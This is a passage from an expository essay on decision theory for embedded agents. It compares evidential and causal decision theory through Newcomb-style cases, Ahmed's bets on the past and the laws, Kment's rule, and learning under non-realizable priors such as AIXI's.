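Soares and Fallenstein give an example that involves no memory loss but requires a perfect predictor. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay $100 million on request. The researcher explains this setup to the program and asks for the money only if either there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and the program would refuse.

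Once the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the program expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. Under EDT, it should therefore pay, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. But a program that pays will receive the request whenever there is no scandal, and will lose $100.2 million on average, compared with only $0.6 million for a program that refuses.

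### The tickle defense

Ellery Eells argued that EDT doesn't give such advice to an agent that knows its own motives. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a tickle in the little finger that someone facing Newcomb's problem feels if and only if the million is in the box. Once they have checked for the tickle, they learn nothing more about the million from their choice, so they might as well take both boxes.

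Real agents rarely have such a convenient sign of the hidden state, but Eells thought that their own beliefs and desires could serve as one. He assumed that a hidden state can influence a rational person's choice only by changing what they believe or want. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence about the hidden state that its act would provide.

Suppose that U influences the agent through an urge to perform A = 1 when U = 1 and A = 0 when U = 0, and that the agent goes against the urge only when N = 0. If it notices an urge to perform A = 1, it can rule out every microstate with U = 0. It then compares $10 with $11 and performs A = 0. If it notices the opposite urge, it compares $0 with $1 and again performs A = 0, so noticing the urge has the same effect as reading the record.

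Eells did not fully explain how the agent acquires this self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher V. As the agent approaches certainty about its choice, it gains this self-knowledge, and the correlation between act and state fades.

In the sealed-record example, let q be the probability that U matches the act. The values are then V(A=1) = 10q and V(A=0) = 10(1 − q) + 1. At q = 0.9, the agent leans toward A = 1. As its confidence in A = 1 grows, q falls, until at q = 0.55 both acts are worth $5.50. If the agent became any more confident, A = 0 would have the higher value and the agent's confidence in A = 1 would drop. It therefore remains inclined toward A = 1 but never becomes certain. Skyrms concluded that self-knowledge does not reliably make EDT agree with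 CDT.

Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop thinking at this point. Since q is still above 0.5, its act is still evidence of something that further reflection might uncover. In his model, the correlation keeps weakening however confident the agent is. The agent may lean toward A = 1 at first, but it then shifts toward A = 0. At q = 0.5, A = 1 is worth $5 and A = 0 is worth $6, so the agent ends up certain that it will perform A = 0. This is a plausible account of careful deliberation, provided that the agent can eventually discover everything its act would reveal.

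### Influences below awareness

Lewis doubted that this condition would always hold. He accepted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices depend partly on something else.

Suppose that U affects which considerations come to the agent's mind, and the agent cannot detect this by introspection. When it finishes deliberating, its probability for U = 1 given A = 1 is still 0.9, and EDT recommends A = 1. Huttegger accepts that the defense fails in this case. He says that such an agent does not act with integrity, because it believes that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule helps determine its act. He considers agents with integrity the most natural subject of decision theory. But covering only agents with integrity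 is a serious limitation, because an embedded agent has no guarantee that it can detect everything in its brain or circuits by introspection.

The defense can still work if the hidden influence comes after the decision. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* discusses Bas van Fraassen's suggestion of a gene that causes cancer and also affects whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that the agent's real option is to try to smoke. Trying is not evidence of the gene, so EDT gives the agent no reason not to try. Likewise, if U affected only how the agent's hand moved, trying to perform A = 0 would not be evidence about U.

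Unknown desires are harder to deal with. The post points out that an agent can maximize expected utility without knowing its beliefs and desires. The agent also can't count on discovering them just by becoming confident of its choice. Smoking is still bad news until the agent is certain that it will smoke, and at that point not smoking has probability zero, so EDT can't assign it a value.

Another of Ahmed's arguments requires less self-knowledge. Suppose someone knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if they refrain, this will be their reason. Refraining then shows only that they respond to bad news, which has nothing to do with the gene. But then smoking isn't bad news about the gene after all, so EDT gives them no reason to avoid it.

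The blog post replies with a case in which the agent doesn't know whether smoking is bad news. The gene causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Everyone who has the gene smokes, which is rational given their desires. The agent does not have the gene but doesn't know that, and it can't tell how strong its own desire is. Refraining would be excellent evidence that it is healthy, so EDT tells it to refrain, even though it would slightly enjoy smoking and come to no harm. The post expresses some doubt about whether the case is coherent, but the case does seem to avoid Ahmed's argument.

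Ahmed's argument also raises a problem for the $9 in the sealed-record example. If an agent performs A = 1 whenever EDT recommends it, and nothing interferes, it will perform A = 1 for both values of U and earn $5 on average, a dollar less than an agent that always performs A = 0. The $9 is accurate only for a population of agents whose acts follow U.

### Ahmed's case for EDT

Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, argues that people make better decisions by thinking about what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's earlier book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that one of Ahmed's main arguments is simplicity, since evidential decision theory does not need information about causes. An embedded agent whose prior doesn't include a causal graph has a particular reason to value this.

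Another argument for EDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. Even if Ahmed is right about Newcomb's problem, the trading program's losses show that the argument does not support EDT in every case. Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility they obtain, and conclude that EDT wins in Newcomb's problem but loses in the kitten problem. The predictor's forecast depends on how the agent makes decisions, but the parasite's presence does not. The sealed record is more like the parasite, since U does not depend on the agent's decision rule.

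Ahmed also has to answer the simplest argument for A = 0, which is that it pays $1 more whatever U is. He holds that this kind of argument, called dominance reasoning, works only when the act is not evidence about the state. Everyone agrees that it needs some restriction. Otherwise students could argue that they should never study, because they would have more free time whether they pass or fail. Causal decision theorists say the students' argument fails because studying causes people to pass, while Ahmed says it fails because studying is evidence that they will. He thinks the argument for A = 0 also fails because the choice of A is evidence about U.

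He adds that causal decision theorists do not follow dominance reasoning consistently. In one example, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that follows CDT may take both boxes and bet "right", which earns $25 whatever the predictor expected. Taking only the opaque box and betting "wrong" would have earned $75 either way.

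Weirich replies that an agent directly controls each choice at the time it is made, but controls a sequence of choices only indirectly. CDT can therefore apply dominance reasoning to single choices and reject it for sequences. An agent that follows EDT also does worse than it could have here. If the predictor is reliable enough, the agent takes one box and bets that the prediction was right. This earns $50 less than taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong, whatever the predictor expected. But Ahmed never claimed that an agent should avoid such a loss.

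Frank Ramsey held that an agent deciding what to do must regard its act as irrelevant to the past, although other people can treat the act as evidence. This principle would also avoid the problem, and EDT would then recommend A = 0. Ahmed rejects it. A fully Bayesian agent cannot just add the principle either, because its prior already determines the probability of U = 1 given A = 1.

### Sequences of acts

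When an agent acts several times, EDT has to specify how much of its future behavior it should treat as evidence. Everitt and colleagues develop two versions. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e what the agent experiences afterwards, and π its policy, which specifies an act for every possible history. The agent adds up utility over a fixed lifetime. The action-evidential value is

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

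where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π, and is zero once the lifetime is over. The policy-evidential value replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, a, π), which also conditions on the agent following π for the rest of its life. In terms of microstates, the agent keeps only those in which all its later acts agree with π.

Everitt and colleagues require a policy-evidential agent to be time consistent, which means that it must still want to follow its policy when the time comes. This rules out most policies that might seem to make rain less likely by having the agent do something very improbable whenever it rains. Once it is raining, the improbable act will usually not be the best one.

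The two versions disagree in a longer story about the parasite. The agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who removes the parasite at a cost of 4 units of utility. If it doesn't go, it may meet a kitten. Healthy agents always meet one, but infected agents do so only 20 percent of the time. As before, infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. The model requires every agent to act twice, so those who meet no kitten still choose between "yes" and "no" with equal probability, although this choice has no effect. Of 100 agents who don't see the doctor, 50 are infected:

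| Infected? | Meets a kitten? | Second act | Agents | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Yes", no effect | 20 | −10 |
| Yes | No | "No", no effect | 20 | −10 |
| Yes | Yes | Pets it | 8 | −9 |
| Yes | Yes | Leaves it alone | 2 | −10 |
| No | Yes | Pets it | 10 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Leaves it alone | 40 | 0 |

Under both versions, an agent that meets a kitten should leave it alone. The action-evidential agent treats leaving it alone as evidence only once it has met the kitten. At the first step, it expects to meet no kitten and be sick with probability 40/100, and to meet a kitten and leave it alone with probability 60/100. Of the 42 agents who meet a kitten and leave it alone, 2 are infected, so the expected utility in that case is −10 × 2/42, or about −0.48. The expected utility of skipping the doctor is therefore 40/100 × −10 + 60/100 × −0.48, or about −4.29. This is worse than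 the −4 from seeing the doctor, so the agent sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole plan from the start. It counts only the agents whose second act is "no" or leaving the kitten alone. Of these 62 agents, 22 are sick, so skipping the doctor is worth −220/62, or about −3.55, and the policy-evidential agent stays at home. It takes its plan to leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, before it has met any kitten.

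This result depends on the second act, even though that act has no effect. If agents who met no kitten had nothing further to choose, all 40 of them would fit the policy. The policy-evidential agent would then keep 82 cases, 42 of them sick, and skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12, so it would see the doctor too. A choice that changes nothing can therefore reverse the agent's decision about treatment, which means the decision depends on which of the agent's movements count as acts.

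The two versions also differ in the sealed-record example if the agent can open the record before it acts and its decision to open it gives no evidence about U. Either agent expects $9 if it leaves the record sealed and performs A = 1, and expects to perform A = 0 if it opens the record. The action-evidential agent values opening the record at $6, because R is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The policy-evidential agent values opening it at only $2, because it already treats its later choice of A = 0 as evidence that R = 0. The policy-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $7 to keep the record sealed, while the action-evidential agent would pay up to $3. If agents opened the record and performed A = 0 every time, they would earn $6 on average.

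## What does causal decision theory tell such an agent to do?

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts what an act would bring about and ignores what it would reveal about the past. In the sealed-record example, R copies U before the agent acts, so no intervention on the act can change it. The probability that R = 1 is therefore P(U=1) = 0.5 for both acts, and the expected payoffs are

do(A=1): 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5

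do(A=0): 0.5 × $11 + 0.5 × $1 = $6.

CDT recommends A = 0, whereas EDT with the original prior recommends A = 1. If the agent gives U = 1 probability p, the expected payoff under CDT is 10p dollars for A = 1 and 10p + 1 dollars for A = 0, so CDT recommends A = 0 regardless of p or how closely the act follows U.

The second step of the law sets the act register A from U and N. The intervention do(A=0) replaces this step with A = 0 and leaves U, N and the copying of U into R unchanged. If U = 1 and N = 4, the law produces A = 1, but do(A=0) produces a world with U = 1, N = 4, R = 1 and A = 0. None of the 20 microstates in the agent's prior leads to this combination under the law, yet CDT gives it a weight of 1/20.

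For each act, CDT considers all 20 combinations of U and N, and half of them conflict with the law in this way:

| Intervention | Record R | Combinations the law allows | Combinations it excludes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=1) | 1 | 9 | 1 | $10 |
| do(A=1) | 0 | 1 | 9 | $0 |
| do(A=0) | 1 | 1 | 9 | $11 |
| do(A=0) | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1 |

CDT's $5 and $6 come from averaging over all the combinations, while EDT's $9 and $2 come from averaging over only those the law allows. An embedded agent that is certain of the law needs a reason to count combinations the law excludes, because nothing outside the world could replace one of its laws.

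### Either the past or the laws

One possible reason is that CDT is about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But as Jocasta's case showed, acting differently would have required either a different past or a violation of the laws. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that several authors have used this dilemma to construct counterexamples to CDT.

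Suppose that U = 1 and N = 4, so the agent performs A = 1 and earns $10. There are several ways the world could have contained A = 0 instead:

| What is different | U | N | Act register at the start | Record R | Payoff for A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law fails at step two | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | $11 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $11 |
| U | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| The act register does not start blank | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $11 |

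If the agent had performed A = 0, it would have lost nine dollars if U had been different, and gained one dollar if the difference had been somewhere else. A theory of what would have happened therefore needs a rule for which differences to allow.

On David Lewis's account, the imagined past matches the actual past until shortly before the act. Then there is a small miracle, such as the firing of a neuron that did not actually fire, after which everything follows the actual laws again. This is the first row of the table in the example. Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman instead keep the laws and let the past differ all the way back. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, report Dorr's argument that this is harmless because the differences are small and very specific, such as the exact arrangement of some atoms.

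Dorr's view leads to the second row if a change in N counts as smaller than a change in U. Albert's account of causation gives a reason to change N rather than U, since it holds other macroscopic facts fixed and R is a record of U but not of N. So in this case one can reject miracles and still agree with CDT that A = 0 would have paid more.

### Is the act up to the agent?

The choice between changing the past and changing the laws is also central to a famous argument that determinism rules out free choice, Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Let H describe the exact state of the world before anyone was born, and let L be the laws. The argument runs:

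1. If determinism is true, H and L together necessitate everything the agent does.
2. Nobody has any choice about H.
3. Nobody has any choice about L.
4. If nobody has any choice about certain facts, nobody has any choice about what they necessitate.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do.

Denying determinism may not help much. As Schwarz points out, we don't think of rational choices as random events either.

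Lewis answered by distinguishing the ability to break a law from the ability to do something one would have done only if a law had been broken. He claimed only that people have the second ability. Someone who kept still could have raised a hand, and if they had, something would have violated an actual law. But the violation would have come before the hand went up, and raising the hand would not have caused it.

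Barry Loewer keeps the third premise and rejects the second. According to the Mentaculus, the theory he developed with Albert, if an agent had decided differently, the laws and almost all of the macroscopic past would have been the same, but the microscopic past would have been slightly different. Loewer counts this as influence over the past. People don't notice it because they cannot tell which microscopic details depend on their acts, and so cannot use it to get anything they want. In the sealed-record example, the agent would have this kind of influence over N but none over U, which has left a record.

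Loewer's reply works only if more than one history obeys the laws. In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2022) considers laws that allow exactly one, and mentions a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics as a realistic example. In such a world, no lawful past is compatible with a different decision. Any statement about what would have happened under the same laws is then trivially true, because there are no alternatives, and Chen concludes that this is a limit of Loewer's account. The agent could still have a choice in the modest sense.

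Even under ordinary determinism, Loewer's influence is harmless only while nobody cares about the microscopic past. A bet can make someone care about it.

### A bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie, who is certain of determinism, a choice of two bets on P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now take Bet 2. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

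| | P is true: the past determined Bet 2 | P is false: the past determined Bet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot causally affect anything that happened 10 million years before Christ, so CDT uses the same probability p for P whichever bet she takes. In dollars, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. At p = 0.5, Bet 1 is worth $4.50 and Bet 2 is worth −$4.50.

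Yet if Suzie takes Bet 1, she is certain to lose a dollar, because the past must have determined that she would take it, which makes P false. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she is certain to win a dollar. She could win $10 or lose $10 only by doing something the past and the laws had ruled out. EDT leaves out these two outcomes and recommends Bet 2.

This case is harder for CDT than the sealed record because no lawful history contains the $10 prize for Bet 1, whereas an agent that performs A = 0 when R = 1 does earn $11 in one of the 20 microstates. A causal decision theorist might reply that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor has the same structure, and that many people still favor taking both boxes. Ahmed answers that everyone he asked about Suzie's bets, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. He also argues, independently of this informal survey, that nobody sensible believes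 in a perfect predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

Ahmed argues that CDT does not let Suzie cross out the impossible outcomes before applying it. Before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability above zero. Since P is about the distant past, she must give the same probability to the claim that P would be true if she took Bet 1. CDT therefore has to count the $10.

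She could avoid this by accepting that the past depends on her act. On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, P would have been false if she had taken Bet 1, and the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that this gives the answers Ahmed wants. But it is doubtful that the resulting theory is still causal. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Brian Hedden accepts that it is not. He argues that under determinism, either the past or the laws would be different if the agent acted differently, even though the act cannot cause that difference. He thinks agents should base their decisions on this wider kind of dependence instead of causation.

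Some philosophers would call the dependence causal. On the agency theory, an act causes whatever remains correlated with it when a free agent controls the act directly. Suzie's choice would then cause P to be true or false. Ahmed objects that under determinism every act would affect all the past events that determined it, which he thinks is too far from what anyone means by causation.

Ahmed also thinks that giving up determinism would not help much. Suppose the laws make a certain match between act and past only 80 percent likely. Ahmed sets the payoffs so that Bet 1 wins $3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses $1, while Bet 2 wins $1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses $3. Bet 1 then loses 20 cents on average and Bet 2 gains 20 cents, but CDT still recommends Bet 1. This version is less convincing because all four outcomes are now possible, so a causal decision theorist can defend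 Bet 1 in the same way as A = 0 in the sealed-record example.

### A bet on the laws

In another of Ahmed's cases, a scientist is almost certain of a deterministic theory L and must end a paper by affirming or denying it. The scientist values writing a truth at 1 and a falsehood at 0, and cares about nothing else. Affirming L is obviously right, but CDT never ranks it above denying L.

To see why, let G be the claim that the past was in a state that, if L is true, leads the scientist to affirm L. The scientist cannot influence the past, so G has the same probability g under either act. Affirming L can be correct only if G is true, because if L were true and G false, the scientist would have denied L. Affirming is therefore worth at most g. Denying L can be wrong only if G is false, so denying is worth at least g. Denying is therefore worth at least as much as affirming, even if the scientist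 is 99 percent confident of L but thinks the two acts equally likely, so that g is about 0.5.

This argument requires only that the probability of the past be the same for both acts. It does not depend on small miracles. Adam Elga has similarly argued that no theory that ranks acts by supposing that the agent performs them can recommend both affirming the laws and taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem tied to the same laws. Affirming L is worth at most g and denying it is worth at least g, so affirming can at best tie with denying. A causal decision theorist might reply that g rises as the scientist becomes confident of affirming L, but these bounds hold even when g is close to 1.

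If the past may vary and the laws may not, the scientist can safely affirm L. In response, Williamson and Sandgren offer a bet on history. In it, a scientist who is certain of determinism is also almost certain that the universe was once in some exact state, and must affirm or deny that it was. On Dorr's view, if the universe was in that state and the scientist affirms it, a denial would also have been true, because the past would then have been slightly different. So the scientist may deny something that is almost certainly true.

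The bet on history is less realistic than the bet on the laws. It works only if the claim about the past is so exact that a tiny change would make it false, and nobody has strong evidence for such an exact claim about the whole universe. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a decision theory should still get such cases right, and that causal decision theorists are poorly placed to object to far-fetched examples because they rely on Newcomb's problem.

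Their own proposal keeps both the past and the laws. If these determine that the scientist affirms L, then it is impossible for the scientist to deny L in a world with the same past and laws. They consider such a world anyway, and allow no more impossibility than the different act requires. The combination U = 1, N = 4, R = 1 and A = 0 is a small example. Their proposal therefore gives the do-operation a meaning that doesn't require anyone to break a law. Affirming L now succeeds if L is true, and denying it succeeds if L is false. The drawback is that the agent has to assign utilities to worlds that could not exist. The proposal also leaves Suzie with Bet 1, since it makes the $10 prize legitimate to consider.

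Williamson and Sandgren also suggest that the scientist is betting on the laws of the actual world, which stay the same whatever alternatives we imagine. If someone insisted that the bet is about whatever laws would hold after each act, Williamson and Sandgren would deny that the scientist faces a genuine decision, because the act would change the facts about what each act leads to.

### Leaving out what the laws exclude

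Howard Sobel and James Joyce make a similar reply to Suzie's bets. Joyce argues that if each state of the world in a decision problem allows only one act, the agent is finding out what it will do instead of choosing. If he is right, CDT's bad advice in such a problem is no objection to the theory.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, tests this reply with an agent who is nearly certain of determinism. The agent can bet on determinism, which pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, or against it, which loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If the agent has a real choice only when determinism is false, it should consider only that case and bet against determinism to win the dollar. Kment finds this conclusion clearly wrong, and it is hard to disagree.

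Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept that Suzie has a decision to make and change CDT instead. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent first drops every act-state combination it is certain would violate the laws. For each act, it then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to one and calculates expected utility as in CDT. The only remaining outcome is a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so Suzie should take Bet 2.

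Sandgren and Williamson illustrate the idea with Simone, who can accept a bet that pays a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. She is 99 percent sure of H, but she knows that H and the laws together determine that she will refuse. Under CDT, the bet is worth about $9,900. Sandgren and Williamson value it at −$10, because Simone could win the car only by violating the laws.

Their theory depends on how finely the agent describes the states. It uses states just detailed enough to specify how the payoff depends on the act. In the sealed-record example, these states are R = 1 and R = 0. The law allows both acts in each state, so the agent drops nothing and performs A = 0, as it would under CDT.

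But suppose the agent also receives N cents whatever it does. The states must now include both U and N, and the law allows only one act in each state. The agent therefore drops half the combinations of U and N for each act and keeps exactly the microstates that EDT uses. A = 1 is now worth $9.045 and A = 0 is worth $2.045, so adding a few cents that the agent cannot influence reverses the recommendation.

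In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, as they intend it to. The N-cent bonus supports this doubt because it turns a case where their theory agrees with causal decision theory into one where it agrees with evidential decision theory.

It is also unclear how certain the agent must be before it drops an outcome. If Suzie were only 99 percent sure that she is determined to take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false, she would go back to taking Bet 1 under a rule that requires certainty. A lower threshold would avoid this, but any specific choice of one seems arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson do not choose between these options.

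### Keeping every unaffected fact

Kment thinks that CDT misunderstands why causes matter. On his view, an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision does not causally affect, including the laws and the past, and ask which act is best given those facts. The agent cannot instead hold fixed every fact that is already settled. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Dmitri Gallow assumes that facts about the future are as settled as facts about the past. On that assumption, an agent that held them all fixed would have nothing left to choose.

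Let b be a complete description of the unaffected facts, and let V(a, b) be the value of the outcome when the agent performs a and b is true. Kment proposes the rule

U(a) = Σ_b P(b | b is compatible with a) V(a, b).

When the agent evaluates an act, it ignores every background that rules the act out. If it is certain that the background leaves both acts open, it ignores none, and the rule agrees with CDT. If it is certain that the background determines its act, the backgrounds compatible with an act are exactly those in which it performs that act, and the rule agrees with EDT. An agent unsure which is the case takes a weighted average.

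This rule gives the right answer to Suzie's bets without counting impossible outcomes, and unlike Selective Causal Decision Theory, it does not depend on how finely the states are divided. It also handles bets that mix the past with chance. In one of Kment's examples, someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 0.4 probability of heads. Raising an arm wins $1 if the coin landed heads or the past determined that the arm would stay down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past determined that the arm would stay down. The agent cannot raise its arm if the past determined that it won't, so raising it wins only on heads, with probability 0.4. Keeping it down wins on tails, with probability 0.6. Kment argues that Selective Causal Decision Theory would instead recommend raising the arm, because winning and losing are both lawful outcomes of either act.

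For a fully Bayesian agent certain of deterministic laws, however, Kment's rule is equivalent to EDT. In the sealed-record example it gives $9 for A = 1 and $2 for A = 0, and it also implies that such an agent should leave the kitten alone for fear of the parasite. The rule again assigns no value to an act with probability zero, because the act is incompatible with every background the agent considers possible.

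The rule also makes the expected values of acts jump. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty and that the predictor is 99 percent reliable. If the agent is certain that the past leaves its act even slightly open, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it becomes certain that the past determines its act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the probabilities change just as suddenly. When the past leaves both acts open, the agent has no background to ignore. When the past determines the act, the agent must evaluate each act by ignoring every background that leads to the other.

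This explains the jump but doesn't make the advice easier to accept. In the sealed-record example, N could have been in the world from the beginning, or it could come from a truly random event at the moment of acting. In both cases the act would match U 90 percent of the time, and the record and the payoffs would look the same to anyone who could not see N. Yet under Kment's rule the agent should perform A = 1 in the first case and A = 0 in the second, so whether it should take the extra dollar would depend on a fact about physics that it may never be able to discover.

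## What changes when the agent's prior leaves out the true world?

An embedded agent's prior may give no weight to the actual world. Such a prior is called non-realizable. The agent can still condition on what it sees, but this only moves probability from one false hypothesis to another.

### Why the truth is hard to include

An agent's prior can leave out the true world because the agent is too small to represent it. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an embedded agent has to rely on models that fit inside the world they describe. A world made of 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, about 10³⁰. If 60 of the switches make up the agent, it has only 2⁶⁰ internal states, too few to have one for each microstate, let alone to store a probability for each. It could use a prior with a short description, such as one that makes all microstates equally likely, but an agent with that prior could not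 trust its own records. A useful prior has to favor some hypotheses over others, and the agent may not have room for the true one.

More computing power would not remove the problem. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has no limit on its computing power and considers a vast class of environments. Each environment ν gives a probability for a series of percepts e (observations and rewards), given a series of acts a. AIXI averages these probabilities:

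ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the acts, which the agent supplies. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI then performs the first act of the best plan according to ξ.

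The class of environments AIXI can consider consists of those whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. Such a program's estimates rise toward the right number, but there is no general way to tell how close they are. AIXI chooses an act by comparing values that depend on these estimates. An act that looks worse so far may turn out to be better as the estimates rise, so finding the better act is harder than approximating the probabilities. AIXI's own behavior therefore falls outside the class, and so does a world that contains a second AIXI.

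The truth about an embedded agent depends on its prior, which creates a further difficulty. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each have a list of policies the other might follow. Suppose the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and may change the second player's best policy, which may then be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy can restart the process. Each player needs a list that already contains the best policy for the other player, given the other player's list.

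### What a grain of truth guarantees

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the true process. More exactly, there must be a constant c > 0 such that ρ(h) ≥ c ν(h) for every finite history h, where ρ(h) is the prior probability of h and ν(h) is its true probability. If the true process is one of the agent's hypotheses, its prior weight can serve as c.

If the agent's prior gives the true world a weight c greater than zero, its expected forecasting errors, measured in bits and added up over all time, cannot exceed log₂(1/c). With a weight of 1/1,024, for example, the limit is 10 bits. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the agent's forecasts of the whole future also converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. Neither result requires the world to be simple or to keep behaving in the same way.

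Ordinary AIXI can benefit from these results without predicting itself. Its acts are inputs, like the decision to take an aspirin in Dawid's example, so the prior only has to include the true environment. But good forecasts do not ensure good choices. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of the computer used to measure program length can make AIXI misbehave drastically, whereas in pure prediction, changing the computer only changes the error bounds by a constant.

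They also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Even a foolish policy meets this standard, because some environment rewards it.

### A repeated sealed record

A small example shows how an agent learns when all its hypotheses are false. Suppose the agent plays the sealed-record game many times. Each round has a new U, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent reads the record after it acts. It uses EDT and cares only about the current round. Since it always does what its calculation recommends, its act does not track U. But it gives equal weight to two other hypotheses:

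- Tracking: A matches U 90 percent of the time.
- Coin: A is a fair coin toss, independent of U.

The tracking hypothesis includes a connection between A and U that doesn't exist, while the coin hypothesis correctly leaves it out but wrongly makes the act random. Both give A = 1 a probability of 0.5, so the act alone doesn't change the agent's odds between them. A match in the record has probability 0.9 under tracking and 0.5 under coin, so it multiplies the odds on tracking by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

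If w is the weight on tracking, the probability that U matches the act is 0.5 + 0.4w. In dollars,

V(A=1) = 5 + 4w and V(A=0) = 6 − 4w.

EDT therefore recommends A = 1 while w is above 1/8, or 0.125. One possible series of records goes as follows:

| Records read | Latest record | Odds on tracking | Weight w | V(A=1) | V(A=0) | Next act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 0.50 | $7.00 | $4.00 | A = 1 |
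| 1 | match | 1.8 | 0.64 | $7.57 | $3.43 | A = 1 |
| 2 | mismatch | 0.36 | 0.26 | $6.06 | $4.94 | A = 1 |
| 3 | match | 0.648 | 0.39 | $6.57 | $4.43 | A = 1 |
| 4 | mismatch | 0.130 | 0.11 | $5.46 | $5.54 | A = 0 |

Matches and mismatches are equally likely, because U is random and the act does not depend on it. One of each multiplies the odds by 0.36, an average factor of 0.6 per round. The odds have to fall from 1 to 1/7, which takes about four rounds at this rate. In 11 of the 16 possible series of four records, the agent switches to A = 0 by the end of the fourth round.

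The first switch may not last. If the next record in the table matched A = 0, the weight on tracking would rise to 0.19 and the agent would go back to A = 1. In the long run, though, the weight goes to zero. On average the agent performs A = 1 between six and seven times in total, losing a dollar each time compared with performing A = 0.

Even without a grain of truth in its prior, the agent here ends up with the right forecast of the record for both acts, because the coin hypothesis is right about that part of the world. But it never learns to predict its own acts. After a thousand rounds of A = 0, it still gives A = 1 a probability of 0.5 in the next round. No evidence can change this, because both hypotheses fix that probability at 0.5.

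The agent also gets no more evidence about what A = 1 would pay. Suppose another of its hypotheses agrees with coin except that, from round 100, A = 1 pays $10 regardless of the record. As long as the agent performs A = 0, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative weights never change. If tracking has almost disappeared and the new hypothesis has weight v, A = 1 is worth 5 + 5v dollars and A = 0 is worth $6. If v is below 0.2, the agent never tries A = 1. If the new hypothesis is true, this costs the agent $4 in every round from then on.

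A more patient agent might try A = 1 once to find out, but not if it believed strongly enough that a single A = 1 would end all future payments. Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs like this dogmatic. The agent never takes the action that would prove them wrong, so it can stay on a poor policy forever.

### A universal prior over acts as well as percepts

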